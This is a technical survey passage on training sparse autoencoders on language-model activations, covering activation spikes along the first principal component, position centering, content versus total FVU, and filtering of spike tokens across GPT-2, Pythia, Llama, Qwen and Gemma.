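In Delisle and Tan's measurements of Gemma 2 2B, with texts of up to 512 tokens, PC1 accounted for 70.8% of the variance. Leaving out column 0 did not change this share, but leaving out special tokens lowered it to 11.8%. With a limit of 128 tokens, leaving out column 0 lowered the share from 76.5% to 66.7%. Left padding would explain these results, because it puts the BOS token in column 0 only when a text fills the row. The token counts fit this explanation. Adding a BOS token lengthens a text by one token unless the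 text already fills the limit. It added 128 tokens across the 128 texts at the limit of 512, so none of them filled the row, and 78 at the limit of 128, so 50 did. With left padding, column 0 would therefore have held no BOS tokens in the first case and 50 in the second. Counting positions over real tokens only, which the attention mask identifies, avoids the error.

Developers often pack several documents into one long sequence to save computation. Without a mask between documents, tokens can attend to earlier documents, so their activations may depend on their position in both the sequence and their own document. If a mask blocks this attention, each document should behave like a separate text, at least in a model with RoPE, because moving a whole document does not change the distances between its tokens.

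Huber and colleagues filled a window of 128,000 tokens with 64 copies of the same 2,048-token block and compared Llama 4 Scout's activations at the last content token of each copy. The activations differed between copies, and the differences grew from layer to layer. The ten most likely next tokens stayed largely the same, but their probabilities and order changed. If a mask had fully separated the copies, RoPE alone should not have caused these differences. Attention between copies or rounding errors could have, but Huber and colleagues do not identify the cause, and they used only one input text. If a researcher runs the same document at two offsets and the activations match, distance from the start of the document is the right index for the position means.

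In chats, tokens at the same absolute position often belong to different speakers. Centering by absolute position therefore shrinks the difference between speakers, as it does for any concept tied to position. If 10% of the tokens at position 50 and 80% of those at position 500 belong to the assistant, centering leaves the assistant's tokens with 90% of that difference at position 50 but only 20% at position 500. In chats with several turns, the assistant's share can rise and fall repeatedly across positions.

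For comparing the assistant's replies, grouping tokens by speaker and distance from the start of the turn makes more sense than grouping them by absolute position alone. The chat template's fixed markers between turns should have their own means, since they are the same tokens in every conversation. Centering by speaker removes the average difference between speakers, so it is unsuitable for a probe that has to tell them apart. Absolute position may still have an effect within each group. A least-squares fit can estimate this effect along with that of distance from the start of the turn, if turns start at different positions. If all prompts have the same length, the two indices differ only by a constant, and the fit cannot separate their effects.

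Spike tokens may also need their own group. Delisle and Tan replaced each activation's PC1 component with the average PC1 component at that position and measured the effect on next-token prediction.

| Model | Loss without changes | PC1 component set to its overall mean | PC1 component set to its position mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
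| Pythia 6.9B | 2.97 | 3.38 | 3.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

In GPT-2 and Llama, the position mean worked almost as well as the real value, because large PC1 values occur mainly at the first token. In Pythia and Qwen, it repaired only part of the damage. Position evidently does not determine which tokens have large PC1 values in those two models, so grouping by position alone mixes those tokens with ordinary ones.

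### Position means beyond the context window

Models learn to use texts up to a maximum length, called the context window. Dong and colleagues studied position means inside and outside this window. They computed the means at each layer from 32,000 web texts of equal length and called them positional vectors. Most of their experiments used versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, that they had trained further with a 2,048-token window and different position encodings.

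Inside the window, later position means depend heavily on the first few tokens. When Dong and colleagues removed the position part from the vectors that attention passes on from the first four tokens in Llama 3 8B, perplexity rose from 6.7 to over 1,000, and the similarity between the old and new means at later positions fell to 0.21. The same change at positions 32 to 256 had almost no effect. This suggests that means fitted on texts with a BOS token may be wrong for texts without one, even far from the start.

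Beyond the window, the means changed sharply in most models, along with the quality of the predictions.

| Model | Context window | Perplexity inside the window | Perplexity at twice the window | Similarity between means inside and beyond | Attention to the initial tokens, inside and far beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8,192 | 6.7 | over 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.47 and 0.005 |
| Yi 9B | 4,096 | 7.1 | 103 | 0.24 | 0.68 and 0.056 |
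| Small model without position encoding | 2,048 | 11.8 | 351 | 0.71 | 0.17 and 0.0006 |

Dong and colleagues also tested whether the unfamiliar means cause the poor predictions. In a version of TinyLlama without position encoding, they subtracted the position means after the fourth layer and added a stretched copy of the means from inside the window. Perplexity on books fell from over 1,000 to 15.6 at 4,096 tokens, but rose from 11.9 to 13.5 at 2,048 tokens. The means therefore seem to cause much of the failure, at least in this small model.

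Some methods extend the context window by changing the rotation speeds in RoPE. In TinyLlama, one such method stretched the sequence of means by a factor of 2.05 for a target length of 4,096 tokens and 3.75 for 8,192, so the mean at position 2,000 in an extended model may resemble the original mean at position 1,000. Means are valid only for the settings used to fit them, and if the stretch depends on input length, even a single model needs several sets of means.

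These results are also a reason not to use a formula to extend means from short texts to later positions. Cosine waves fitted to positions 1 to 512 would give position 600 the mean of position 425, because the usual waves are symmetric about the end of the fitted range. Reusing the mean from the last estimated position is safer if the means are drifting slowly by then. A few long texts are enough to check this, but only for positions inside the window.

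The models in these experiments had windows of at most 8,192 tokens, far shorter than those of many current models. Huber and colleagues compared a 1.1-billion-parameter model before and after they extended its window from 2,048 to 128,000 tokens. The query vectors changed mostly in the coordinates that RoPE rotates slowly, and they changed about as much at early positions as at late ones. The comparison used a single repeated text and did not measure position means, but it suggests that researchers should re-estimate the means at all positions after such training, including those the old window covered.

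## Experiments on centering and rescaling before dictionary training

Dividing each activation by its norm before training an SAE made little difference in most of the models tested, and in one model it made the SAE much worse. Removing PC1 before training and restoring it afterwards worked better. The main evidence comes from Delisle and Tan, who subtracted the global mean in every experiment and never trained an SAE on position-centered activations. A brief search found no experiment in which the same SAE was trained with and without subtracting position means, so the evidence on position centering is indirect.

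### How PC1 dominates the training data

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. They collected activations from a middle block of each model on five million tokens of Wikipedia text, split into passages of at most 128 tokens. Each dictionary had four times as many directions as the activations had coordinates, and TopK kept at most 64 latents per token. For most models they trained five SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data.

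PC1 accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance at these layers. A small number of spike tokens is enough to cause this. In GPT-2, about 1.4% of tokens have very long activations, and the error figures that Delisle and Tan report imply spikes roughly 3,000 long and a variance of about 4,100 outside PC1. The spikes then contribute

0.014 × 0.986 × 3,000² ≈ 124,000

to the variance, which is 97% of the total.

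The share of variance along PC1 depends strongly on the layer. In Pythia 160M, it was 5% at the input, about 93% from layer 3 to layer 5, and 6% after the final normalization. In untrained copies of the model, it never exceeded about 5%. This fits the earlier finding that a few blocks create the spikes and a few later blocks cancel them.

The table shows results for six of the models. A latent recurs if an SAE trained with another seed has a latent whose direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of the first. The top 50 are the latents whose removal harms the model's predictions most.

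| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | All latents that recur | Top 50 that recur | Top 50 that recur, PC1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.004 | 0.141 | 47% | 5.5% | 73% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96.2% | 0.009 | 0.227 | 63% | 6% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.008 | 0.255 | 66% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 48% | 6% | 99.5% |
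| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 0.047 | 0.208 | 58% | 87% | 93.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 0.067 | 0.217 | 58% | 92% | 94.5% |

### What explained variance hides

The Qwen SAE explains 99.96% of the variance but leaves 33% of the content variance unexplained. PC1 alone accounts for 99.89% of Qwen's variance, so content makes up only 0.11%. A third of that is about 0.04% of the total, which is all the error in the standard score.

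If an SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, its content FVU is about 1/(1 − w₁) times its total FVU, where w₁ is PC1's share of the variance. For Qwen, the formula gives a ratio of 893, and Delisle and Tan measured 891.5. The formula was accurate to within 0.2% for all nine models they checked.

The standard score, total FVU, can therefore rank SAEs in the wrong order. The Qwen SAE is 180 times better than the Gemma 2 9B SAE by total FVU but about 50% worse by content FVU.

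Total FVU changes with the length of the test sequences, even for a single dictionary. Delisle and Tan tested a published SAE for Pythia 160M on sequences of 128, 512 and 2,049 tokens. Total FVU rose from 0.024 to 0.063 to 0.119, an apparent fivefold deterioration. But content FVU fell slightly, from 0.194 to 0.189 to 0.178. Spike tokens probably make up a smaller share of longer sequences, since PC1's share of the variance fell from 88% to 33%.

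### Why the most important latents differ between runs

Delisle and Tan measured a latent's importance by setting it to zero in the SAE's reconstruction, passing the result to the model and recording how much the next-token loss rose. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents did not recur in another run, compared with about 27 expected for 50 latents chosen at random. Three other ways of ranking the latents gave similar results in GPT-2.

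This happens because many different sets of latents can rebuild PC1 equally well. Suppose an activation is a·v, where v is the direction of PC1 and a is positive. One latent with the direction v rebuilds it exactly. But two latents can do so as well, with the directions

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u and d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

where u is any unit vector perpendicular to v. If both have the coefficient a/(2 cos θ), their components along u cancel and the sum is a·v. At an angle of 60 degrees, both coefficients equal a.

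Both solutions have zero error. TopK limits how many latents are active but not how large they are, so training does not favor either solution. A second run may find a different u. If the two vectors u are perpendicular, the directions from the two runs have a cosine of cos² 60° = 0.25, far below the threshold of 0.7. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many exact solutions exist for an isolated signal of this kind, and they call the latents that together reconstruct the signal "tiles". Each model had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of the active dictionary, and at most 2.6% of a model's tiles recurred.

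The example also shows why tiles look important. Setting one of the two latents to zero halves the PC1 component and leaves an error of 0.87a along u, a direction in which the activation had no component. For a spike of length 3,000, the error has length 2,600. Delisle and Tan removed only the parts of the top 50 latents that lie outside PC1, leaving the PC1 component intact, and this reproduced 97% of the total damage in GPT-2 and 92% in Qwen.

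A tile's high rank thus depends partly on using zero as the replacement value. In another test, the researchers replaced each active value with a different active value of the same latent. The share of the top 50 that recurred rose to 83% in GPT-2, but only to 52% in Qwen and 27.5% in Pythia 1.4B. GPT-2's tiles may have such similar values on different spike tokens that swapping them preserves most of the cancellation.

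In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 activations and found that latents that recur in nearly every run carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Removing latents that almost never recur did much less damage, even when they removed four times as many. This need not contradict the findings above, because they removed random samples from each group, and a few dozen tiles would be rare in those samples. Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and recurrence over the whole dictionary, and the reversal affects only the top of the ranking.

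Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the latents that do not recur across runs still span similar subspaces in each run. This fits the tiling explanation, since different runs can cover the same region with different directions.

PC1's share of the variance predicts most of the differences between models. The two Gemma models have the lowest shares, and their top 50 latents recur more often than their other latents. At the last block of Pythia 1.4B, where PC1 explains only 11% of the variance, 96% of the top 50 recur without any correction. Llama 3.1 8B falls in between, even though its PC1 share is as high as GPT-2's. Its tiles are active almost only at the BOS token and account for less of the total importance.

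A penalty on the size of the latents also makes the top 50 recur. In the example, the two coefficients add up to 2a, while a single latent along v has a coefficient of only a, so an L1 penalty favors the single latent. Adding such a penalty to GPT-2's TopK SAEs raised the recurrence of the top 50 from 6% to 95% and left content FVU at 0.139. But total FVU was still 29 times smaller than content FVU, so the standard score was no more informative than before. The penalty's strength also needs care, because the same coefficient switched off nearly all latents in a separate set of GPT-2 runs. Delisle and Tan do not explain the discrepancy, but a different scaling of the reconstruction loss could cause it.

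### Removing PC1 and adding it back

Delisle and Tan's main proposed remedy is to subtract the global mean from the activations and project out PC1 before training the SAE. Before passing the reconstruction to the model, they add back the mean and the token's original PC1 component. Position centering would work similarly, but it would add back a stored vector for each position, whereas this method needs one extra number for each token.

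Content FVU fell by 34% in Qwen and by 1% to 5% in the other eight models. Replacing Qwen's activations with reconstructions raised the next-token loss by 0.065 instead of 0.115. The PC1 component gives this method one more number per token than a standard SAE, so the researchers also trained versions with 63 latents instead of 64. These kept 99% of the improvement in content FVU in Qwen and 68% to 80% in the three other models they tested.

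Most of the gain in Qwen came from the spike tokens. On these tokens, 63 of the standard SAE's 64 active latents had directions partly along PC1 (a squared cosine of at least 0.01), which left almost none for content. Removing PC1 cut the content error on spike tokens by 88%. On ordinary tokens, where 27 of the 64 active latents lay partly along PC1, the error fell by 15%. In GPT-2, only three active latents lay partly along PC1 on an ordinary token, and the error on ordinary tokens fell by 2%.

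Other measures improved less. The share of all latents that recur rose from 48% to 61% in Qwen but fell from 47% to 44% in GPT-2, so PC1 explains only a small part of why dictionaries differ between runs. Delisle and Tan also had one language model describe each latent and another use the description to predict where the latent would be active. Descriptions of the top latents became more accurate in GPT-2, Qwen and three Pythia models, but less accurate in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Classifiers that used 20 latents to predict the topic or sentiment of a text gained or lost less than one percentage point on average in every model.

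A researcher who only needs a reliable importance ranking doesn't have to retrain the SAE. Excluding latents whose squared cosine with PC1 was 0.01 or more from the ranking made 77.5% to 96% of the remaining top 50 recur, and removed at most 4% of the active dictionary.

### Normalization, whitening and PC1 removal compared

Delisle and Tan compared several kinds of preprocessing on four models, with three seeds each. All versions began with global centering:

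- **Standard** SAEs had no further preprocessing.
- **Unit norm** divided each centered activation by its own norm.
- **Coordinate normalization** first subtracted the mean of the token's coordinates, as LayerNorm does, and then divided by the norm.
- **Whitening** rotated activations onto their principal components and divided each component by roughly its standard deviation.
- **PC1 removal** used 63 latents plus the PC1 component.

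They reversed the preprocessing before scoring, so all content FVUs in the table are in raw units.

| Preprocessing | GPT-2 | Pythia 1.4B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.137 | 0.221 | 0.323 | 0.198 |
| Unit norm | 0.138 | 0.222 | not tested | not tested |
| Coordinate normalization | 0.138 | 0.222 | 0.474 | 0.195 |
| Whitening | 0.134 | 0.218 | 0.196 | 0.200 |
| PC1 removal | 0.134 | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.195 |

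Coordinate normalization changed content FVU by about 1% or less in three of the four models (GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma), with an improvement in Gemma. Combining it with PC1 removal gave a higher content FVU than either method alone in GPT-2 (0.147) and a slightly higher one in Pythia. In Qwen, coordinate normalization raised content FVU by 47% and the next-token loss with reconstructions from 2.50 to 2.66.

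Delisle and Tan do not explain the result for Qwen, but their other figures suggest that the spike tokens cause it. About 1.9% of Qwen's tokens have spikes, and their length is about 15,000 by the calculation used for GPT-2. The spikes therefore add a component of length about 280 to the global mean. Subtracting the mean shifts every ordinary token by that length in the opposite direction. The content of an ordinary token has a typical length of about 70, so its centered activation is about 290 long, roughly one-fiftieth the length of a spike.

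After normalization, an error on a spike token counts only 1/2,500 as much in training as an error of the same size on an ordinary token. Training therefore does little to improve the reconstruction of spike tokens' content, but content FVU in raw units still counts those errors in full. In the standard SAEs, spike tokens accounted for 26% of the content error in Qwen, compared with 0.6% in GPT-2 and 1.2% in Pythia 1.4B, so larger errors on spike tokens would affect content FVU much more in Qwen.

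Spike tokens alone could account for the increase if the typical content error on a spike token grew from about 145 to 240, or from 1.0% to 1.6% of the spike's length. A separate error for ordinary tokens in the normalized SAE would show whether this happened, but Delisle and Tan do not report one.

The result also depends on the order of the steps. Delisle and Tan centered the activations and then normalized them, whereas Gao and colleagues normalize the original activations. Because of the offset of 280, ordinary centered activations in Qwen have a cosine of about 0.97 with the direction opposite to the spike, so they point in nearly the same direction. Normalizing the original activations would avoid this and might give a different result in Qwen.

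Whitening did best in Qwen, but there it was close to a milder form of PC1 removal. To avoid dividing by tiny numbers, Delisle and Tan divided each component by √(λ + ε), where λ is the component's variance and ε is one ten-thousandth of PC1's variance. In Qwen, PC1's variance is about 4.2 million, so ε is about 420. The other 3,583 components have an average variance of about 1.3, so whitening divided nearly all of them by about √420 ≈ 20, and PC1 by about 2,000. This shrank PC1 a hundredfold relative to most other components and left the relative sizes of those components almost unchanged.

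However, whitening increased the error along PC1. It raised total FVU in Qwen to 2.4 times the standard value, and about three quarters of that error lay along PC1. Despite this, next-token loss was 2.46, compared with 2.47 for PC1 removal and 2.50 for the standard SAE. Delisle and Tan report that *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Saraswatula and Klindt, 2025) also found that whitening made reconstructions less accurate but improved classifiers that use only a few latents.

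Rescaling did not help with recurrence in crosscoders either. A crosscoder is an SAE that reconstructs two sets of activations from one shared set of latents. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on four pairs of activation sets from Pythia 1.4B. Only 2% to 4% of the top 50 latents recurred, whether the two outputs shared one scale or each had its own. After PC1 removal, 83% to 93% recurred. Removing a random direction instead had no such effect, so the extra number per token does not explain the benefit by itself.

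### Why one dictionary has two scores

Delisle and Tan found very different scores in raw and normalized units for the GPT-2 dictionary that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained on normalized activations. Its ratio of content FVU to total FVU is 10.9 in raw units and 1.03 in normalized units. If the dictionary reconstructs PC1 well, the formula 1/(1 − w₁) implies that PC1 holds 91% of the variance in raw units and about 3% in normalized units.

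Normalization causes this drop because it gives every activation the same length. Without it, a spike 40 times as long as an ordinary activation contributes about 1,600 times as much to the variance. Spikes are too rare to dominate the variance after normalization.

A ratio near 1 means that total FVU accurately reflects content error in those units, not that normalization produced a better dictionary. In the controlled comparison on GPT-2, the SAEs trained with and without normalization had almost the same content FVU. A fair comparison of published dictionaries should therefore convert their reconstructions to the same units and report content FVU alongside total FVU.

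### A learned vector for each token

Subtracting a different vector for each group of tokens can help an SAE, at least when the groups are based on which token appears. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, estimated that 35% to 45% of the latents in a published GPT-2 SAE mainly rebuild common single tokens. To free these latents for other uses, they added a table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary:

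x̂ = b + Σ z_j d_j + ℓ(token)

On layer 8 of GPT-2, SAEs with the table needed about 25% fewer active latents than standard SAEs to reconstruct activations equally well. Across the GPT-2 layers that Dooms and Wilhelm tested, SAEs with the table reached the final scores of standard SAEs 6 to 10 times faster. In Pythia 1.4B, replacing activations with reconstructions at layer 12 raised the next-token loss by 4.5% with the table and 7.6% without it. At layer 20, the increases were 12.1% and 15.5%. The Pythia SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens, so the gap might narrow with more training.

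They also rated 20 latents from each of several GPT-2 SAEs by hand, without knowing which SAE each came from. On a complexity scale from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep meaning), the average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK SAEs. They caution that the sample is small.

Some of the gain may come from the table's extra parameters. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 768 coordinates per activation, so the table holds 38.6 million numbers, about twice as many as the encoder and decoder weights together. A table of position means for GPT-2's 1,024 positions would hold only 0.8 million. It would also probably help less, because an SAE can represent a gradual change across positions with a few latents but needs many to represent thousands of tokens.

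The token table also differs from position centering in that Dooms and Wilhelm add the token's vector to the reconstruction but do not subtract it from the encoder's input. With a position table built this way, latents would not need to reconstruct the offset, but position would still shift the thresholds of content latents, which position centering prevents.

### Latents that encode position

SAEs trained without subtracting position means learn latents for position, and per-token normalization does not prevent this. In Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, which have normalized inputs, the two most frequently active latents both track position. One is active on about 40% of tokens and becomes stronger later in the text. The other is active on about 35% and becomes stronger toward the start, except at the first token. The same two latents appeared in dictionaries of different sizes.

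The earlier derivation predicts such a pair, with opposite directions, but Gao and colleagues do not report whether the two directions are opposite. They add that both latents would apparently be active more often if TopK did not suppress their smaller values.

A third latent represents the first token, where its value is usually between 14.6 and 14.8. It is also weakly active on other tokens, so it is active on about 30% of tokens in total. Gao and colleagues suspect that the weak activity is only interference from other activations that happen to overlap with the first-token direction. Together, the three latents account for about 0.40 + 0.35 + 0.30 ≈ 1 active latent per token, which is about 3% of the latents available to an SAE that may use 32 per token.

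Sun, Stolfo and colleagues sort frequently active latents into six classes, only one of which tracks position, so frequent activity alone does not identify a position latent. Latents in other classes respond to a sustained topic or to part of speech, or promote next tokens that begin with the same character. One class lies almost entirely within the first few principal components. Position centering should leave most of these latents in place.

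The simplest setting for studying position latents is the input to GPT-2's first block. Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, an informal research note, examined the position latents of an SAE trained there. At this point the activation is exactly the sum of a token embedding and a learned position vector:

x(c, t) = e(token) + p_t

Subtracting the position mean removes p_t and leaves the token embedding minus the average embedding at that position. If each token is equally common at every position, the subtraction preserves all the differences between tokens. An SAE trained on the result would have no position information to encode, so any position latents it learned would indicate an error in the means. In later layers, position and content interact, so no subtraction can separate them this cleanly.

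### What the indirect evidence suggests about position means

Subtracting position means would probably remove most of PC1 in GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, leaving little of it for the tiles to reconstruct, because the earlier replacement test suggested that position largely determines the PC1 component in these models. In Qwen and Pythia 6.9B, spikes also occur at positions that vary from text to text, and subtracting position means would leave those spikes in the data.

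Removing PC1 leaves most information about position in place. Delisle and Tan used linear regression to predict the logarithm of a token's position from its activation and measured R², the share of variance the prediction explains.

| Model | PC1 component only | Activation without PC1 | Full activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
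| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.97 |

The improvements from removing PC1 therefore do not show whether removing the gradual drift with position would help. An SAE trained without PC1 can still learn latents for that drift.

The benefit on ordinary tokens is probably small. In GPT-2, allowing a PC1-removal SAE 64 latents instead of 63 lowered content FVU by 0.0008, or about 0.5%. If position takes up about one active latent per token, freeing that latent should lower FVU by a similar amount. The gain could be larger if existing position latents only roughly follow the curve of the position means, because subtracting the exact means would also remove the approximation error. Content latents might also become easier to interpret once position no longer shifts their thresholds, but an error score would not measure this.

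*ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a prediction made from an earlier layer's activations instead of a position mean. It fits an affine map from one layer's activations to a later layer's, trains an SAE on what the map fails to predict, and adds the prediction back to the SAE's reconstruction. In Pythia 1.4B, the experiment replaced the activations at four layers at once with these reconstructions. The new SAEs explained less variance than standard ones (78% to 86%, compared with 82% to 90%) but preserved the model's predictions better when each SAE received the model's original activations. With 320 latents per layer, the next-token loss was 2.40, compared with 2.26 for the unmodified model.

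The advantage was less consistent when later SAEs received activations that earlier replacements had already changed. Standard SAEs then did better with very few latents, and the new SAEs did better with 160 or 320 latents. The dictionaries of Poduval and colleagues also contained fewer near-duplicate directions. Classifiers that used five of their latents were more accurate, with the largest gain at 40 active latents per layer (87.9% compared with 84.9%).

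These results show that an SAE can benefit when a simpler model handles a predictable part of its input. They do not isolate the effect of position, because the affine map also removes any content that the earlier layer already represents. Subtracting position means may also affect explained variance differently, because the map starts from an imperfect reconstruction of the earlier layer and carries over the reconstruction errors, whereas a token's position is known exactly.

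A direct test would train two SAEs on the same activations with the same seeds and number of latents, one after global centering and one after position centering. Both runs should exclude spike tokens, because otherwise the test would mostly measure the effect of removing them. The researcher would add the means back and score both SAEs against the same variance, since position centering shrinks the denominator of FVU. Apart from reconstruction error and next-token loss, the most useful measurement would be the share of each latent's variance that position explains. If position centering works as the derivations predict, the latents that mostly track absolute position should disappear, and position should explain less of the variance of the others.

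## Leaving out the first token: practice and tests

Leaving out the first token removes nearly all spikes in GPT-2, and in Llama 3.1 8B if the text starts with a BOS token. In Pythia and Qwen, many spikes remain because later tokens have them too. For those models, researchers have to find spike tokens by their norm and leave them out, or keep the tokens and remove the spike direction.

### What published SAEs leave out

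According to Delisle and Tan, three public collections of SAEs (Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope) exclude start (BOS), end and padding tokens. This excludes the first token only because these models' tokenizers put a BOS token there. Qwen Scope instead drops activations with extreme norms from its training data, using an unspecified cutoff. Gao and colleagues evidently kept first tokens, since their GPT-2 dictionaries contain a latent that represents them.

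Excluding the first token brings total FVU much closer to content FVU. Content FVU is 31 times total FVU in the Llama 3.1 8B SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained and tested with BOS tokens, but 1.02 times total FVU in Llama Scope at the same layer. For the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the ratio is 3.3 in Delisle and Tan's SAEs and 1.6 in Gemma Scope.

Leaving out special tokens does not always close the gap between content FVU and total FVU. In Gemma Scope 2, content FVU is still 2.1 to 2.2 times total FVU for two of the three layers of Gemma 3 1B that Delisle and Tan tested. If these SAEs reconstruct PC1 well, PC1 accounts for a little over half of the variance even without special tokens. Either some of the remaining tokens have spikes or ordinary tokens vary strongly along one direction, and a histogram of activation norms would show which is true.

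### Position or token type?

Delisle and Tan recomputed PC1 after leaving out different tokens. They used 128 Wikipedia texts, cut off at 128 tokens.

| Model | BOS token added | PC1's share, all tokens | Without position 0 | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | no | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
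| Pythia 160M | no | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | no | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | no | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | yes | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | no | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

In GPT-2, whether a token has spikes seems to depend only on its position. The first token is an ordinary word or piece of a word, different in each text, and leaving it out is enough to exclude the spikes.

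In Gemma, the spike seems to come from the BOS token. PC1's share of the variance is small without a BOS token, so ordinary tokens at position 0 do not produce comparable outliers. When there is a BOS token, leaving out position 0 has little effect, probably because of the left padding discussed earlier.

In Llama, position and token type can interact. With a BOS token, no later token seems to have a spike, but without one, PC1 still explains 91% of the variance after the first tokens are removed. We can estimate how many later tokens have spikes from the ratio of PC1's variance to the rest of the variance, which is 56 for all tokens and 10.4 without the first ones. If every first token has a spike and all spikes are about equally long, removing the 128 first tokens left a little under a fifth of the spikes, or about 30 among 9,808 tokens.

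The same calculation for texts of up to 512 tokens also gives about 30, so these spikes probably occur within the first 128 tokens. Delisle and Tan do not identify the tokens. Delimiters are likely candidates because Sun and colleagues found that they can become spike tokens. But the same delimiters apparently have no spikes when a BOS token comes first, so a list of token types would not reliably identify the spike tokens.

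For Llama, it is therefore best to add a BOS token to every text and then leave it out of the analysis. Researchers use a similar method for image models, where outliers can occur at any patch, by adding extra tokens, called registers, to hold the outliers. In one such model, DINOv2, Delisle and Tan redirected the output of 50 neurons to a register, which lowered PC1's share from 96% to 4%. However, content FVU rose from 0.34 to 0.43, so the SAE did not reconstruct the remaining activations any better. They did not test whether adding a start token to Pythia or Qwen would gather the spikes at that token.

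The share of tokens with large norms shows that Pythia and Qwen also have spikes after the first token. First tokens make up about 1.3% of all tokens in these short texts, and tokens with large norms make up 1.4% in GPT-2, 1.9% in Qwen and 2.9% in Pythia 1.4B. So nearly all of GPT-2's spikes are at the first token, while about a third of Qwen's and more than half of Pythia's occur later. This agrees with the earlier test that replaced PC1 components with their position means.

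### Why a few missed spikes matter

Removing two thirds of Qwen's spikes lowers PC1's share by only 0.2 percentage points because each spike is so long. Suppose a fraction p of tokens have spikes of length S, and the variance outside PC1 is C. For small p, PC1 has more than half of the variance if

p · S² > C

With the earlier estimates for GPT-2 (S = 3,000 and C = 4,100), one spike in 2,200 tokens is enough to bring PC1's share to half. For Qwen, with S = 15,000 and C = 4,900, one in 46,000 is enough. To bring the share below half, a rule for excluding spikes has to catch about 97% of them in GPT-2 and 99.9% in Qwen. Recomputing PC1's share after exclusion is safer than assuming the rule worked.

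Where excluding the first token works, it also makes the importance ranking of latents more consistent between runs. In an experiment with ten GPT-2 SAEs, only 5.5% of the 50 most important latents recurred in another run. When Delisle and Tan left the first position out of the ranking, 70% recurred, without any retraining. For SAEs trained without PC1, the same change made almost no difference (65.4% and 65.7%). The instability of the GPT-2 ranking therefore comes almost entirely from the first token of each text.

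Leaving out the first token during training was less effective. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on later tokens only and then ranked the latents on all positions, 40% of the top 50 recurred, probably because the ranking included a token that the SAEs had never learned to reconstruct. Training and evaluation should leave out the same tokens.

### Filtering by norm

A norm cutoff can catch spikes anywhere in the text. Because Qwen Scope's cutoff is unknown, Delisle and Tan tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on its SAEs for Qwen3 8B. At layers 7 and 18, all three cutoffs removed the same share of tokens, about 0.8%. The gap in norm between ordinary tokens and spike tokens is evidently wide at these layers, so the exact cutoff hardly matters there. At layer 30, the two lower cutoffs again removed 0.8%, but the highest removed nothing, so researchers should check the gap at each layer.

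The filter has a large effect on the scores. These figures are for SAEs that use 50 active latents:

| Layer | Total FVU, all tokens | Content FVU, all tokens | Total FVU, filtered | Content FVU, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.02 | 178 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 18 | 0.23 | 21 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

The filtered columns use a cutoff of 10 times the median. At layer 18, total FVU looks better with all tokens included than with filtering, even though the SAE's content error on all tokens is 21 times the content variance.

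Errors this large arise because training an SAE without spikes does not penalize its latents for responding to them. If a latent's encoder direction has a cosine of only 0.05 with a spike of length 15,000, the latent receives an input of 750, more than ten times the length of an ordinary token's content. TopK keeps the latents with the largest inputs, so it selects those that overlap most with the spike, and the reconstruction fills up with content that was not in the activation.

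Delisle and Tan also trained their own SAEs with and without a norm filter. The filter removed training activations whose centered norm exceeded ten times the median. The table gives content FVU on ordinary tokens (those below the cutoff) and the next-token loss when reconstructions replace the activations of all tokens. The versions with PC1 removal use 63 latents plus the PC1 component.

| Model | Content FVU: standard | Filtered | PC1 removal | Loss: standard | Filtered | PC1 removal |
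|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.136 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 4.11 | 5.32 | 4.12 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.229 | 0.228 | 0.227 | 3.20 | 3.50 | 3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.198 | 0.195 | 0.196 | 3.04 | 3.77 | 3.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.278 | 0.343 | 0.236 | 2.50 | 2.87 | 2.47 |

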